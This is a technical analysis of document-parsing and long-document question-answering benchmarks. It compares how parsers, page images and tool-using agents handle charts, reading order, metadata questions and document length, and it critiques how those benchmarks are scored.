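A table of values doesn't replace every chart. One question in the study is how many local maxima, or peaks, a line has. A table with one value per month would miss any peak that rises and falls within a month. Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem with share price charts, which don't indicate whether a parser should record daily, weekly or monthly values.

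### How well do 2026 systems extract charts?

LlamaIndex's two ParseBench benchmarks provide recent results on charts. The April version checks up to ten values per chart on 568 pages, and each value has to appear in the parser's output under the right labels. In November, Doulcet and colleagues replaced these spot checks with a full data table for each of 1,025 charts. The scoring changed, so the two versions' results are not directly comparable.

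| System | Benchmark | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Document Intelligence | April | 86.0 | 1.6 |
| Extend | April | 85.1 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | April | 77.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | April | 69.8 | 30.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | April | 89.9 | 64.8 |
| LlamaParse Agentic | April | 90.7 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, low setting | November | 92.8 | 68.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November | 94.1 | 74.1 |
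| Extend (Parse 2) | November | 84.2 | 85.1 |
| Reducto | November | 84.9 | 89.1 |
| LlamaParse Agentic Plus | November | 94.6 | 92.6 |

In April, a parser could be among the best at tables and still recover almost nothing from charts. Zhang and colleagues found that most parsers either skipped charts or returned only the characters in the picture, so Azure's score of 1.6 doesn't mean that it misread the bars. By November, Extend's newer product was extracting charts about as well as tables. Chart scores still ranged from 1.2 to 92.6 across all 44 configurations, and Doulcet and colleagues note that several default settings produce a description with no data.

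A parser's settings can affect scores as much as the choice of parser. In the April study, Reducto's more expensive agentic mode scored about 16 points higher on charts than its standard mode. Readers of a benchmark report therefore need to know which mode was used, as well as which parser, to interpret the results on chart questions.

The April ranking may also favour Gemini 3 Flash, because an agent using that model drafted the chart answers, which people then checked. When a chart prints no values, a reviewer can easily accept a plausible estimate, and Gemini 3 Flash would tend to make the same estimate again when tested. It scored more than twice as high on charts as the other two small commercial models, and its part in writing the answers may explain some of that lead.

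Charts without printed values are also hard to score fairly. ParseBench normally accepts an estimate within 1 percent of the true value. If an axis from 0 to 500 spans 250 pixels, each pixel represents 2 units. The tolerance for a bar of 418 is then about 4 units, or two pixels, but for a bar of 60 it is 0.6 units, less than a third of a pixel, so a correct reading of the shorter bar is partly luck. Some services shrink page images by default, which makes this worse.

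Both benchmarks measure extraction, so their scores don't directly show what share of chart questions a system would answer correctly. ParseBench-2 penalises each serious error heavily, so Claude Opus 5.5's score of 74.1 doesn't mean that it misread a quarter of the values. A model that has the page image also needs to read only the bars that the question concerns, while a parser has to record all of them without knowing the question.

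## What is lost when layout and metadata are dropped?

The meaning of a passage also depends on context that parsers often discard, such as the heading above it or the date on the cover.

### Reading order

A PDF stores where text sits on the page, so a parser has to work out which line comes next. Suppose the shipping company's report has a page with two columns:

| Left column | Right column |
|---|---|
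| The Asian routes made | The European routes made |
| a profit of 40 million. | a loss of 12 million. |

A parser that reads straight across a two-column page can produce "The Asian routes made The European routes made a profit of 40 million. a loss of 12 million." This output contains the false sentence "The European routes made a profit of 40 million," although the page reports that they made a loss of 12 million.

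A sidebar, a box of text beside the main text, has no single correct place in the reading order. A parser can put it before or after the main text without harm, as long as it doesn't interrupt a sentence. A score that compares the output with one fixed order may therefore penalise a harmless choice.

Page breaks can also interrupt a sentence with the first page's footnotes and page number and the next page's running header. A sentence that runs from page 37 to page 38 may reach the model as "Revenue will fall by 37 Annual Report 2025 4 percent". Many parsers delete headers, footers and page numbers to prevent this, but that also removes information that other questions need.

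Errors like these explain why even the best overall parser in OHRBench did so badly on the reading-order questions.

Even text in perfect reading order doesn't connect a passage with a distant note that changes its meaning. *GDP.pdf* (2026), a benchmark of professional PDF tasks, describes footnotes three pages away from the flowcharts they qualify, and amendments appended at the end of a document. A typical wrong answer cites a real clause that doesn't govern the user's question. The benchmark kept only questions that at least two frontier models had failed, so its scores don't measure how common such errors are in everyday use.

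### Headings, notes and other context

| Context | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Section heading | A figure from a pessimistic forecast passes for the main forecast |
| Running header | A passage from a long filing loses the name of the subsidiary it describes |
| Footnote or source line | The 2024 revenue of 245 million appears without the note about the ferry business |
| Date of issue | A provisional figure passes for the final one |
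| Page number | The model can't say where it found the answer |

*LongDocBench* (Zou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well parsers recover headings and notes. Its team, mostly at the Chinese company Ant Group, is different from the one behind DocBench. The benchmark contains 85 financial reports, textbooks and academic papers, each with a machine-made outline that people corrected. Some outlines are nine levels deep.

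The five parsers in the page-by-page test scored between 93.5 and 96.0 out of 100. The best parser at rebuilding the outline of a whole document scored only 0.55 out of 1 on TEDS, the tree-matching measure also used for tables. Scores were between 0.69 and 0.82 on academic papers, which are short and have shallow outlines, and between 0.44 and 0.48 on financial documents. The best parser, TextIn, led by 0.03, but this may not mean much because TextIn also produced the first draft of the correct outlines.

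The second task was to link each table or figure to its caption, notes and source line. The best score was only 0.63, by GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the researchers had already marked where each table and figure was. Every model did worst on notes, where GPT-5.6 Sol again scored highest, at 0.42.

Zou, Lu and colleagues then measured how much this structure helps with answering questions. They varied only the outline and the links, and kept the parsed text, the questions, the prompt and the answering model (GLM-5.2) the same.

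| Structure added to the text | Recovered by software | Verified by people |
|---|---|---|
| Outline of headings | 30.8% | 46.0% |
| Links to captions, notes and sources | 31.9% | 47.6% |
| Both | 37.9% | 54.3% |

With both kinds of structure, verified versions produced 16.4 percentage points more correct answers than the software's versions. An ordinary search over fixed-size chunks, with no structure, scored 33.0 percent, so a faulty outline was no better than none. The comparison with ordinary search is less controlled than the one between verified and software versions, because adding structure also changed how the system searched.

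Specialised models may do better at rebuilding outlines. *Heading Hierarchy Reconstruction for Complex and Long Documents with Level-Wise Multimodal Memory* (2026) reports averages of about 83 and 84 out of 100 for two models trained on the task, but it used a related measure on other documents, so these scores aren't comparable with the 0.55. Structure also seems to help when the model already has the right page. *Structured Attention Matters to Multimodal LLMs in Document Understanding* (2025) gave four small vision models the evidence pages and reports that adding the text as LaTeX, which preserves the layout, helped them locate the answer.

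### Asking where something is

Some recent tests require models to locate information as well as read it. *FormStruct-Bench* (2026) uses forms laid out as tables and scores field contents separately from the positions of the form's regions.

| Model | Contents of fields | Locating regions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.4 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 74.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66.8 | 8.2 |

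A model can evidently read a form well and still be almost unable to locate regions on the page. Some of this may come from how the models write coordinates. Qwen3.7-Plus scored exactly zero on every region-based measure, which looks more like a format mismatch than a complete inability to see the page. Either way, the low scores matter for products that highlight the source of an answer, but they are weak evidence of whether the answer is right.

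A page's printed number often differs from its position in the file. If eight pages come before page 1 of the shipping report, the page with 12 printed on it is the twentieth page of the file, and it is page 19 in the many programming libraries that count from zero. If the appendix restarts its numbering, the file may also have a second page 12.

A parser can lose either a page's printed number or its position in the file without losing the other. The printed number is text, usually in a header or footer, so it disappears when the parser deletes those. The position isn't written on the page, so it disappears when the parser joins all the pages into one text without marking the breaks. *DocDancer* (2026), a document agent, removes headers and footers as structurally irrelevant, but its search tool returns a page number with every match. That number is presumably the position in the file, so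 the agent could answer "page 20" when the answer key has 12. A benchmark can avoid this mismatch by specifying which number to give.

The labels Databricks added to its text chunks also included the printed page number. *OfficeQA Pro* reports that with labelled chunks, GPT-5.4's score rose from 39.1 to 49.6 percent, Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 45.9 to 49.6, and agents made about 44 percent fewer tool calls. Databricks added all the labels at once, so the results don't show how much the page numbers contributed.

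### DocBench's metadata questions

DocBench has 258 metadata questions, or 23.4 percent of the total. The results on them differ sharply from those on ordinary text questions.

| System | Text questions | Metadata questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, file upload | 87.9% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4, parse-then-read | 79.1% | 54.3% |
| KimiChat | 87.6% | 50.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.8% | 54.3% |
| Llama-3 70B, parse-then-read | 69.2% | 49.2% |
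| People | 81.4% | 77.5% |

The systems in the table are up to 19 points apart on text questions but within about five points of one another on metadata questions. Llama-3 70B could take in only about 8,000 tokens and was much worse at reading than GPT-4, but on metadata it came within two points of GPT-4's upload system. Because metadata scores barely change between a strong reader and a weak one, they probably don't measure reading.

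Zou and colleagues attribute the low scores to systems paying too little attention to the document as a whole, but sometimes the answer may never have reached the model. The paper mentions no page-break markers in the text from its parse-then-read pipeline. Without them, GPT-4 had no direct way to count the pages, although it could have gotten the number of images from the last numbered placeholder.

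In other cases, such as the question about how often a report mentions "scientific ethics", the model has the text but lacks a suitable tool. A language model doesn't keep a running tally as it reads, so it may give a plausible number without having counted. A person can search for the phrase in a PDF viewer. A system that sends the model only a few retrieved passages can't count the mentions in the whole report, however good the model is.

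Even a search for a two-word phrase can miscount if the parsing is poor. It will miss an occurrence if one of the words, such as "scientific", is hyphenated across a line break, or if a footer separates the two words. If the phrase is in the running header, a 40-page report could add 40 mentions that the question's author may not have meant to count.

A few of the metadata questions do test reading. One asks whether several authors wrote a newspaper article about Hurricane Ian, which a reader can check in the byline. DocBench's published answer is that yes, the article is about the hurricane's impact in Florida, which doesn't address the authors. So a wrong answer to a metadata question can have at least four causes, only one of which is poor reading. To find the cause, a tester has to look at what the model received and which tools it had.

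### The same figure in several issues

Some metadata determines which of several correctly parsed numbers is the right one. The Treasury Bulletins used in OfficeQA Pro often publish a provisional figure and revise it later. For instance, the September 2013 issue gives liabilities to foreigners for March, May and June of that year, and the December issue revises those figures. Databricks instructs agents to use the latest revision unless the question names a date or document.

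*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes several attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to answer one such question, about banks' and companies' positions in euros at the end of 2000. The answer is the sum of two differences.

| Source | Calculation | Answer (millions of euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Issues from 2001 | (1,962,446 − 1,957,163) + (657,186 − 619,882) | 42,587 |
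| Issue of March 2002 | (1,950,622 − 1,943,752) + (657,186 − 619,882) | 44,174 |

The correct answer, according to the answer key, is 44,174. In the first attempt, the agent found the 2001 table within a minute and read and added the numbers correctly, but its answer was wrong. With an improved harness, the agent gave the same wrong answer at first. The harness then cleared the conversation and asked the model to review the task with only the question and the files. The model found the March 2002 issue and corrected the answer, after about four minutes in all. This single example was chosen to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often a review helps.

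In this case the agent still had the date. It knew it was reading issues from 2001 but didn't look for a later one. *OfficeQA Pro* reports that agents often stop at the first plausible figure even when told to find the latest. Forcing them to check for revisions led to repeated searches that filled the context window, and agents lost track of results they had already verified.

Oracle pages and lenient grading can both hide this kind of error. If the tester supplies those pages, the agent doesn't have to choose the right issue. The outdated answer is 3.6 percent below the correct one, so it would fail under Databricks' strict scoring but pass if the grader allowed an error of 5 percent.

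A document can also contain two versions of the same term, as in the contract with the crossed-out deadline. To tell which deadline applies, the model needs to see the line through the old one. For the Treasury archive, it needs the date of each issue.

### One total or several?

A benchmark should report metadata questions separately, because they can account for much of the difference between two overall scores. In DocBench's original results, people answered about 114 more questions correctly than KimiChat, the best system. Metadata questions accounted for about 70 of the 114, and without them the gap shrinks from about 10 percentage points to 5.

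*RAG-Anything* (2025) introduces a retrieval system that links text, tables and figures in a graph. It reports DocBench scores for text questions, questions about tables and figures, and unanswerable questions, but not for metadata questions. The metadata questions must still count towards its published total, since that total matches the average of its scores for the five kinds of document, weighted by DocBench's question counts. Subtracting the contributions of the three reported types from the total therefore gives an estimate of the metadata score. All three systems below use GPT-4o-mini to answer.

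| System | Total | Text questions | Metadata questions (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page images, no retrieval | 51.2% | 61.0% | 45% |
| LightRAG | 58.4% | 85.0% | 20% |
| RAG-Anything | 63.4% | 85.0% | 22% |

Both retrieval systems appear to do far worse on metadata than the plain model, which saw up to 50 pages of each file in order. This makes sense because no retrieved passage contains the number of pages in a report. RAG-Anything's lead over the plain model is 12 points in the published total and would be about 23 without the metadata questions. A reader who sees only the total would underestimate how well RAG-Anything finds facts and miss its weakness on questions about counts.

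Newer totals are higher but can be just as uninformative about metadata questions. With GPT-5.2, *DocDancer* reaches 85.5 percent on DocBench, above the human score of 81.2, and its main results give only that total. A system could get the same score while missing about three in five metadata questions if it answered all the others correctly.

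## When is the length of the document the limit?

Suppose the shipping company's annual report is 200 pages long and the revenue table is on page 140. A system that answers correctly from a short extract can fail on the full report in four ways.

| What goes wrong | What the model receives | How a tester can recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| The service refuses the file | Nothing | An error message instead of an answer |
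| The software cuts off the text | Only the pages before the cut | Token counts stop rising as the file gets longer |
| The software shrinks the page images | Every page, with small print unreadable | The number of tokens per page falls in long files |
| The model misses the evidence | Every page, in readable form | It answers correctly when given page 140 alone |

Only the failure in the last row is a reading error. Benchmarks usually mark all four failures as wrong answers, so a drop in score on longer documents doesn't show which ones occurred.

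### How many tokens is a 200-page report?

The 40 annual reports in DocBench average 192 pages and 149,409 tokens of text, or about 780 tokens per page. At that rate, 200 pages contain about 156,000 tokens. Google's rule of thumb, a million tokens for 1,500 pages, gives about 133,000 for the same length.

Page images usually take more tokens than text. Anthropic's documentation estimates about 7,000 tokens for three pages sent as images with their text, or about 2,300 per page. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (Ak, Mohta and colleagues, 2026) measured slightly fewer, about 2,050 per page, for PDFs of 50 to 100 pages sent to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Token counts for images without text vary widely between models. *Document Haystack* (Huybrechts, Ronanki and colleagues, 2025) measured 258 per page for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1,626 for Amazon's Nova Lite.

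| Form of the report | Tokens per page | Tokens for 200 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Text, Google's rule of thumb | 667 | 133,000 |
| Text, at the density of DocBench's annual reports | 780 | 156,000 |
| Images only, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 258 | 52,000 |
| Images only, Nova Lite | 1,626 | 325,000 |
| Images and text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 as measured | 2,050 | 410,000 |
| Images and text, Anthropic's documentation | 2,333 | 467,000 |

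A context window of 200,000 tokens therefore holds about 250 dense pages as text but fewer than 100 as images with text. A window of a million tokens holds the whole report either way.

Gemini 2.0 Flash used a third as many tokens for a page image as a dense page takes as text, but it was worse than Nova Lite at finding printed words in page images at every length tested. Huybrechts and colleagues suspect that the compact encoding lost fine detail, though the two models differ in other ways too.

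### Refused files and shrunken pages

Ak and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 on MMLongBench-Doc and LongDocURL. At the time, Anthropic's API accepted at most 100 pages and 32 MB per request for models with a 200,000-token window, but LongDocURL's files run up to about 150 pages. The table shows the results of sending Sonnet the raw PDFs.

| Length of the file | Score over all questions | Requests that failed | Score on completed requests |
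|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 pages | 57.4 | 8% | 62.4 |
| 125–150 pages | 14.8 | 68% | 46.7 |

The score falls by 42.6 points over all questions, but by only 15.7 on the requests the API accepted. Shrunken images may explain part of the remaining drop, since the API charged about 2,050 tokens per page for files of 50 to 100 pages and about 1,540 for longer ones. Models with a million-token window now accept up to 600 pages, so refusals should be much rarer for files of this length.

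Failed requests can also create a large gap in scores between two models that read equally well. Given the text that the parser MinerU extracted from LongDocURL, Sonnet scored 58.2 and Qwen3.5-9B scored 35.9. However, 895 of the 2,325 requests to the Qwen models failed and counted as zero. On the questions they completed, all three Qwen models scored within two points of one another and of Sonnet.

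The clearest case of shrinking came when Ak and colleagues sent Sonnet pictures of every page without the text. The API accepted 100 images per request, so their software merged the pages of longer files into combined images. The number of tokens per page fell from about 914 to about 60, far too few to hold the text of a dense page. Sonnet scored 44.4 on files under 100 pages and 20.4 on longer ones.

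Splitting the long files into parts of up to 100 pages and combining the answers didn't help Sonnet, which scored 19.3 this way. Ak and colleagues conclude that most of the drop comes from reading whole documents as images, but their other results suggest that this is too general. Qwen3.5-9B received each page as a separate image, and its score fell only from 59.8 on files of 50 to 75 pages to 55.9 on files of 125 to 150.

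In a separate test of resolution, Sonnet received five retrieved pages per question from MMLongBench-Doc. It scored 50.1 when the longer side of each page had up to 2,048 pixels, 48.4 at 1,024 and 29.6 at 512. Above 144 dots per inch, the score fell slightly, and the number of tokens stayed the same because the API reduces each page to a fixed grid.

Smaller pages don't always lower scores, though. *SynthDocBench* joined consecutive pages into vertical strips and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 36.9 percent with one page per image, 72.5 with five and 79.2 with ten. GPT-4o did best with two pages per strip. *SynthDocBench* attributes the pattern to the wider context in each image but doesn't test this explanation, and a limit on the number of images could produce the same pattern. Either way, the number of pages per image can change a long-document score by more than 40 points.

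### Text that the software cuts off

DocBench shows the effect of a small context window, although its 2024 results are now out of date. Its newspaper front pages average 2,909 tokens, about a fiftieth of the length of an annual report.

| Reader | Context window (tokens) | News | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | none | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4, parse-then-read | 128,000 | 93.6% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3 70B | 8,000 | 90.7% | 25.3% |
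| Phi-3 14B | 128,000 | 76.7% | 44.4% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 128,000 | 58.1% | 41.7% |

Llama-3 70B could take in about 5 percent of an average annual report, or roughly ten pages. It beat the much smaller ChatGLM3 by 33 points on the front pages but lost to it by 16 on the annual reports. Its better reading skill hardly mattered when it didn't have the right page.

Besides differing in length, annual reports contain more tables and figures than the other kind of document. But people scored only four points lower on them, so the questions themselves can't be much harder. Zou and colleagues also point to missing text, and note that every pipeline model with a 128,000-token window beat the Llama-3 models on finance.

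Context windows are larger now, but documents can still exceed them. The files in *XL-DocBench* average about 227,000 tokens of text, and the benchmark fills at most 80 percent of each model's window to leave room for the answer. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has a 128,000-token window, therefore received at most about 102,000 tokens of any document.

As with Gemma 7B on DocBench, unanswerable questions can raise a model's overall score and hide how poorly it does on the rest. Given page images, GPT-5.2, which has a 256,000-token window, scored 22.9 percent on *XL-DocBench*, only four points behind GPT-5.4, which has a million-token window. But GPT-5.2 got 88.3 percent of the unanswerable questions right, while GPT-5.4 got 44.9 percent. These questions make up about 14 percent of the benchmark, which implies that GPT-5.2 answered about 12 percent of the other questions correctly and GPT-5.4 about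 24 percent.

### When everything fits

pdfQA removes cut-off text from the comparison. Schimanski and colleagues dropped every file whose parsed text exceeded 128,000 tokens, which left 970 of the 1,982 synthetic questions. The models again read PyMuPDF's text, and the scores run from 1 to 5.

| Model | Files shorter than the median | Files longer than the median |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.56 | 4.23 |
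| gpt-oss-20b | 4.35 | 3.74 |
| Qwen3-Next | 4.27 | 3.85 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.00 | 3.45 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.79 | 3.20 |

All five models did worse on longer files, and the strongest model's score fell the least. But the longer files also contain different material. Every model scored highest on research articles, which are probably shorter than the books and annual reports in the set. Parsing errors may also differ between shorter and longer files, and running the models on the structured source files would show how much those errors matter.

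Schimanski and colleagues also report that models tend to fail more often when the evidence is in the middle of the file, but their results support this only weakly. Four of the five models did worst when the evidence was between 50 and 75 percent of the way through, while three did best when it was between 25 and 50 percent, which is also in the middle. gpt-oss-120b scored 4.38, 4.54, 4.38 and 4.30 for evidence in the first, second, third and fourth quarters of the file.

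Results on position are also mixed in other tests. In *SynthDocBench*, five of eight models read charts worst in the middle third of the document. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.8 percent on the first third, 71.7 on the middle and 78.4 on the last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse towards the end, from 41.8 to 34.2 to 30.1. Each third has only about 200 questions, so a gap of a few points could be due to chance. Huybrechts and colleagues found a mild dip in the middle for Nova Lite on one of their tasks and no pattern for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

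### The same facts as text and as pictures

*Document Haystack* gives the cleanest comparison of long text with long sequences of page images. Huybrechts and colleagues took 25 company financial reports, inserted sentences such as "The secret sport is 'basketball'" on various pages, and cut each report to eight lengths from 5 to 200 pages. They then gave models either the extracted text or an image of every page and asked for the secret sport. In a second set, a picture of a basketball replaced the word.

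The 5-page and 10-page versions leave out the hardest questions, so the fair comparison starts at 25 pages. Every report of that length or longer has 25 inserted facts.

| What the model received | Nova Lite, 25 pages | Nova Lite, 200 pages | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 25 pages | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 200 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | 98.9% | 89.9% | 99.5% | 91.8% |
| Page images | 85.0% | 62.9% | 82.7% | 51.8% |
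| Page images, with a picture as the answer | 61.4% | 37.0% | 67.4% | 38.7% |

The extra 175 pages lowered Nova Lite's score by 9 points and Gemini's by 8 when the pages were given as text, and by 22 and 31 points when they were given as images. Most of the loss on images therefore came from handling many pictures rather than from having more material to search. Both models are small and about two years old, so current models would probably score higher.

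Models are much better at finding one odd sentence in a long text than at answering a professional's question about it. On *XL-DocBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.8 percent from OCR text, and GPT-5.4 scored 37.3 percent from OCR text and 26.9 percent from page images, although both models have million-token context windows. Nearly three quarters of the questions need evidence from more than one page, and the models that read the documents directly did worse as the documents got longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64.8 on MMLongBench-Doc, which has much shorter files, but the questions also differ, so the gap between the two benchmarks doesn't measure the effect of length.

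Length also affects transcription. *Dr. DocBench* (2026), a parsing benchmark with documents of about 100 pages, had vision models transcribe between 1 and 15 pages at a time. Increasing this from one page to 15 raised the reading-order error, where 0 is perfect, from 0.24 to 0.69 for Claude and from 0.16 to 0.47 for GPT-5.5. Transcription of text and tables also got worse. A parser built on such a model should generally process a long file in small pieces, even when the whole file fits.

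### The whole document or a few pages?

Retrieval avoids most length limits because the model receives only a few pages, however long the file is. Ak and colleagues compared the two approaches on MMLongBench-Doc. They used ColQwen2.5, a search model that compares the question with page images, and varied the number of pages passed to the answering model.

| Pages sent as images | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3.5-27B |
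|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.9 | 52.3 |
| 5 | 50.2 | 56.5 |
| 10 | 51.4 | 59.4 |
| 20 | 50.8 | 59.5 |
| All | 47.7 | 58.8 |

Differences of less than about 3 points on this benchmark are within the margin of error, so ten good pages do about as well as the whole file. Five pages also took only about 7,600 tokens, compared with 80,000 for the raw PDF. On LongDocURL, where the whole file often failed or shrank, Sonnet scored 64.1 with five retrieved pages, 41.4 with the raw PDF and 36.0 with all pages as images.

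These runs turned off reasoning before answering, which most people now leave on. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 55.9 to 62.3 on whole documents but only from 54.1 to 56.1 on five retrieved pages. Sonnet gained about 4 points in both settings. With reasoning on, some models may therefore make better use of a whole document than they do in the table.

The main risk of retrieval is missing the right page. For 11 percent of the answerable questions in MMLongBench-Doc, the best single image-search model had no evidence page in its top five results. For BM25, which searched the parsed text, the figure was 34 percent. A question about several pages can fail even when retrieval finds one of them.

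Retrieval also changes how often a model declines to answer. *XL-DocBench* ran GPT-5.4 on whole documents and inside three systems that search the file and pass the model what they find. The last column is an estimate based on the published scores and the share of unanswerable questions.

| What GPT-5.4 received | All questions | Unanswerable | Answerable (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document as OCR text | 37.3% | 70.6% | 32% |
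| Pages found by DeepRead | 32.2% | 27.6% | 33% |
| Pages found by MDocAgent | 35.0% | 22.0% | 37% |
| Pages found by SimpleDoc | 44.0% | 60.7% | 41% |

Two of the three retrieval systems, DeepRead and MDocAgent, score lower overall than giving the model the whole document. On questions that have an answer, all three match or beat it. DeepRead and MDocAgent fall behind because they give the model partly relevant pages, which lead it to answer when it should decline. DocBench found the same pattern for GPT-4 with file upload.

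### How to test for a length effect

Comparing scores on long and short documents confuses the effect of length with the effects of subject, layout and question difficulty. A better test keeps the question the same and adds pages. For the shipping report, the tester could ask for total revenue given page 140 and four neighbouring pages, then given 25, 100 and all 200 pages. The revenue page must have the same text or the same image resolution in every version.

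The questions need the same answer at every length, which rules out most metadata questions. The added pages should resemble the evidence, because a page with last year's revenue is a more realistic distraction than a page of legal notices. The tester also has to check that no added page contains another acceptable answer.

The inserted sentences in *Document Haystack* avoid this problem, but they make the task easier than it is in ordinary use. "The secret sport" appears in both the question and the document, and nothing else in a financial report looks like it. A real question about revenue may match ten tables, and the model has to choose the right one.

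The tester should place the evidence early, in the middle and late in different runs, since software that cuts off text will lose late pages first. Recording errors and input tokens for every request also helps. If the tokens per page fall as the file grows, the service is probably shrinking the images. If the total number of input tokens stops rising, the service is cutting off the text or sending only selected parts of the document.

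Running each version both as text and as page images helps show whether a score falls because the images were shrunk or because the model missed evidence. If the score holds steady on text but falls on images, the images are probably the cause. A sudden fall between 90 and 110 pages suggests a limit in the service, like the 100-image cap that Ak and colleagues ran into, while a gradual fall with a constant number of tokens per page suggests that the model is missing evidence it has received.

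## Do page images or tool-using agents remove the parsing problem?

Most of the errors described so far happen before the model reads anything. A model that accepts images could avoid them by skipping the conversion and looking at the page itself. It would see the line through the old deadline in the contract and the 418 that the parser turned into 413.

A model that answers from a page image still has to recognise the characters. It must tell an 8 from a 3, find the heading above each number and work out which column comes next, and it can get any of these wrong. These errors are harder to find in a model than in a parser. If a parser misreads a number, a tester can open its output and see the mistake. When a model misreads a number in the image and gives the wrong total, there is no text to inspect, and the misreading looks just like a mistake in addition.

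Parsing a page and giving the model its image are also similar approaches, because many parsers are now vision-language models. The main difference is that a parser reads the page once, before anyone has asked a question, while a model working from the image reads it again for each question and can focus on the relevant part. Either could plausibly do better, so comparing them takes experiments.

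### The same pages as text and as pictures

In 2024, Hui and colleagues tested question answering from images on UDA's financial tables. GPT-4o scored 69.8 when it answered from the images, and GPT-4-Turbo scored 72.4 when it answered from GPT-4o's transcriptions of the tables. The gap is small, and the change of answering model may explain some of it. Answering from images still scored slightly higher than answering from raw extracted text and much higher than answering from the classic parser's output.

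*When Good OCR Is Not Enough* found a much larger gap on the difficult documents in InduOCRBench. The search used text in every case, and GPT-5 then answered from either the retrieved passages or images of the pages containing them.

| Documents | Text used for the search | GPT-5 answering from text | GPT-5 answering from page images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | OCR output | 73.5% | 52.9% |
| All types | Gold text | 89.8% | 54.0% |
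| Meaningful colour, underlining or crossing-out | OCR output | 40.3% | 51.6% |

Switching from OCR output to gold text raised the text score by 16 points but the image score by only one. If bad searches had caused most of the image errors, better text for the search should have raised the image score more, so most of the loss seems to occur when GPT-5 reads the page images. The comparison puts images at a disadvantage, though, because the text reader received short passages while the image reader had to find the right lines on whole pages, some so tall or wide that services shrink them.

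Scores were 11 points higher with page images on documents where colour or crossing-out carries meaning, as in the contract, though those questions ask specifically about the styling.

The OfficeQA Pro experiments used newer models. Databricks gave three of them the oracle pages for each question, with no tools, once as page images and once as text from its own parser. The PDFs had no text layers for the models to use.

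| Model | Page images | Parsed text | Extra correct answers with text, out of 133 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.4% | 62.4% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.6% | 50.4% | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.1% | 53.4% | 3 |

All three did better with text, although Gemini's three extra correct answers could be due to chance. Two features of the test should have favoured the images. The parsed text left out all figures, which about 3 percent of the questions need. Databricks had also dropped every question that two earlier agents both answered correctly from its parsed files, which removed many of the questions that parsed text handles best.

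*OfficeQA Pro* attributes the image errors mainly to nested tables and to values in old scans. GPT-5.4 did about 15 percent worse on documents from the 1930s to the 1970s than on later ones, while the other two models did about 5 percent worse.

The choice of input also changes how the models compare. Gemini leads Claude by 13.5 points when they work from images, but by 3 when they work from text. Most of the gap on images comes from how well the two models recognise characters and tables on a scan, so the image scores alone make Claude look like a much worse reader than it is.

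Text does not always beat images, because its quality depends on the parser. On LongDocURL, GPT-4o scored far higher with page images than with text from one parser, but slightly lower than with text from another. These experiments tested images and text separately, whereas the large providers' APIs normally send the model both for a digital PDF. Their users can therefore expect fewer recognition errors than the image-only results suggest. For a scan without a text layer, the model gets only the image, as it did in the image-only tests.

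### How agents handled raw PDFs

An agent has more ways to recover from parsing errors, since it can check one OCR program against another or look at the page itself. Databricks ran the same three models as agents on the Treasury archive, using each maker's own harness (Claude Agent SDK, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI).

In early runs, the agents spent most of their time and tool calls installing PDF software, and answering a question could take two to four hours. Databricks then preinstalled more than 30 packages, based on what the agents had tried to use, including the OCR programs Tesseract, EasyOCR and PaddleOCR. With these packages, the agents performed as follows on the full archive of raw PDFs.

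| Agent | Correct | Minutes per question | Tool calls per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 31.2 | 82 | $4.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 13.1 | 57 | $1.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1% | 26.4 | 75 | $6.21 |

According to *OfficeQA Pro*, no agent tried to read the PDFs with its model's own vision. GPT-5.4 converted pages to images and ran Tesseract on them, even though it can read images itself. About 90 percent of its tool calls ran OCR or other PDF programs. It was still more than twice as fast as Claude because it processed many pages with a single command. Claude made about 65 percent of its calls with its harness's file-reading tool.

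The agents averaged 23.6 minutes per question on raw PDFs and 3.9 minutes on parsed files. Even when Databricks gave them only the pages they needed, they spent most of the remaining time extracting text.

Databricks also tested the bare models on the same oracle pages with web search on, which allows a rough check of whether the tools made up for the agents not looking at the pages.

| Model | Pages shown to the model as images | Agent with tools, same pages as PDF files |
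|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.1% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.6% | 39.1% |

Only Claude gained. Its agent could also run code and work in many steps, so better reading may not explain all 25 points. But with parsed text, which left little to extract, the agent beat the bare model by only about 10 points. This suggests that much of the 25-point gain came from using tools to extract the numbers more accurately than the model could by looking at the page.

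GPT-5.4 did no better with a large set of OCR tools than when it read the page images directly. Gemini's agent scored 13.5 points below the bare model, but it also scored about 10 points lower on parsed text, so most of the gap seems to come from the harness rather than OCR.

On easier material, tools can come close to removing the parsing problem. Databricks tested three agents on 30 questions drawn from a larger set that includes easier ones. Given the right pages, the agents averaged 71.1 percent from PDFs and 72.2 percent from parsed text, a difference of one answer in 90. When they had to search the whole archive, the difference grew to 6.7 points.

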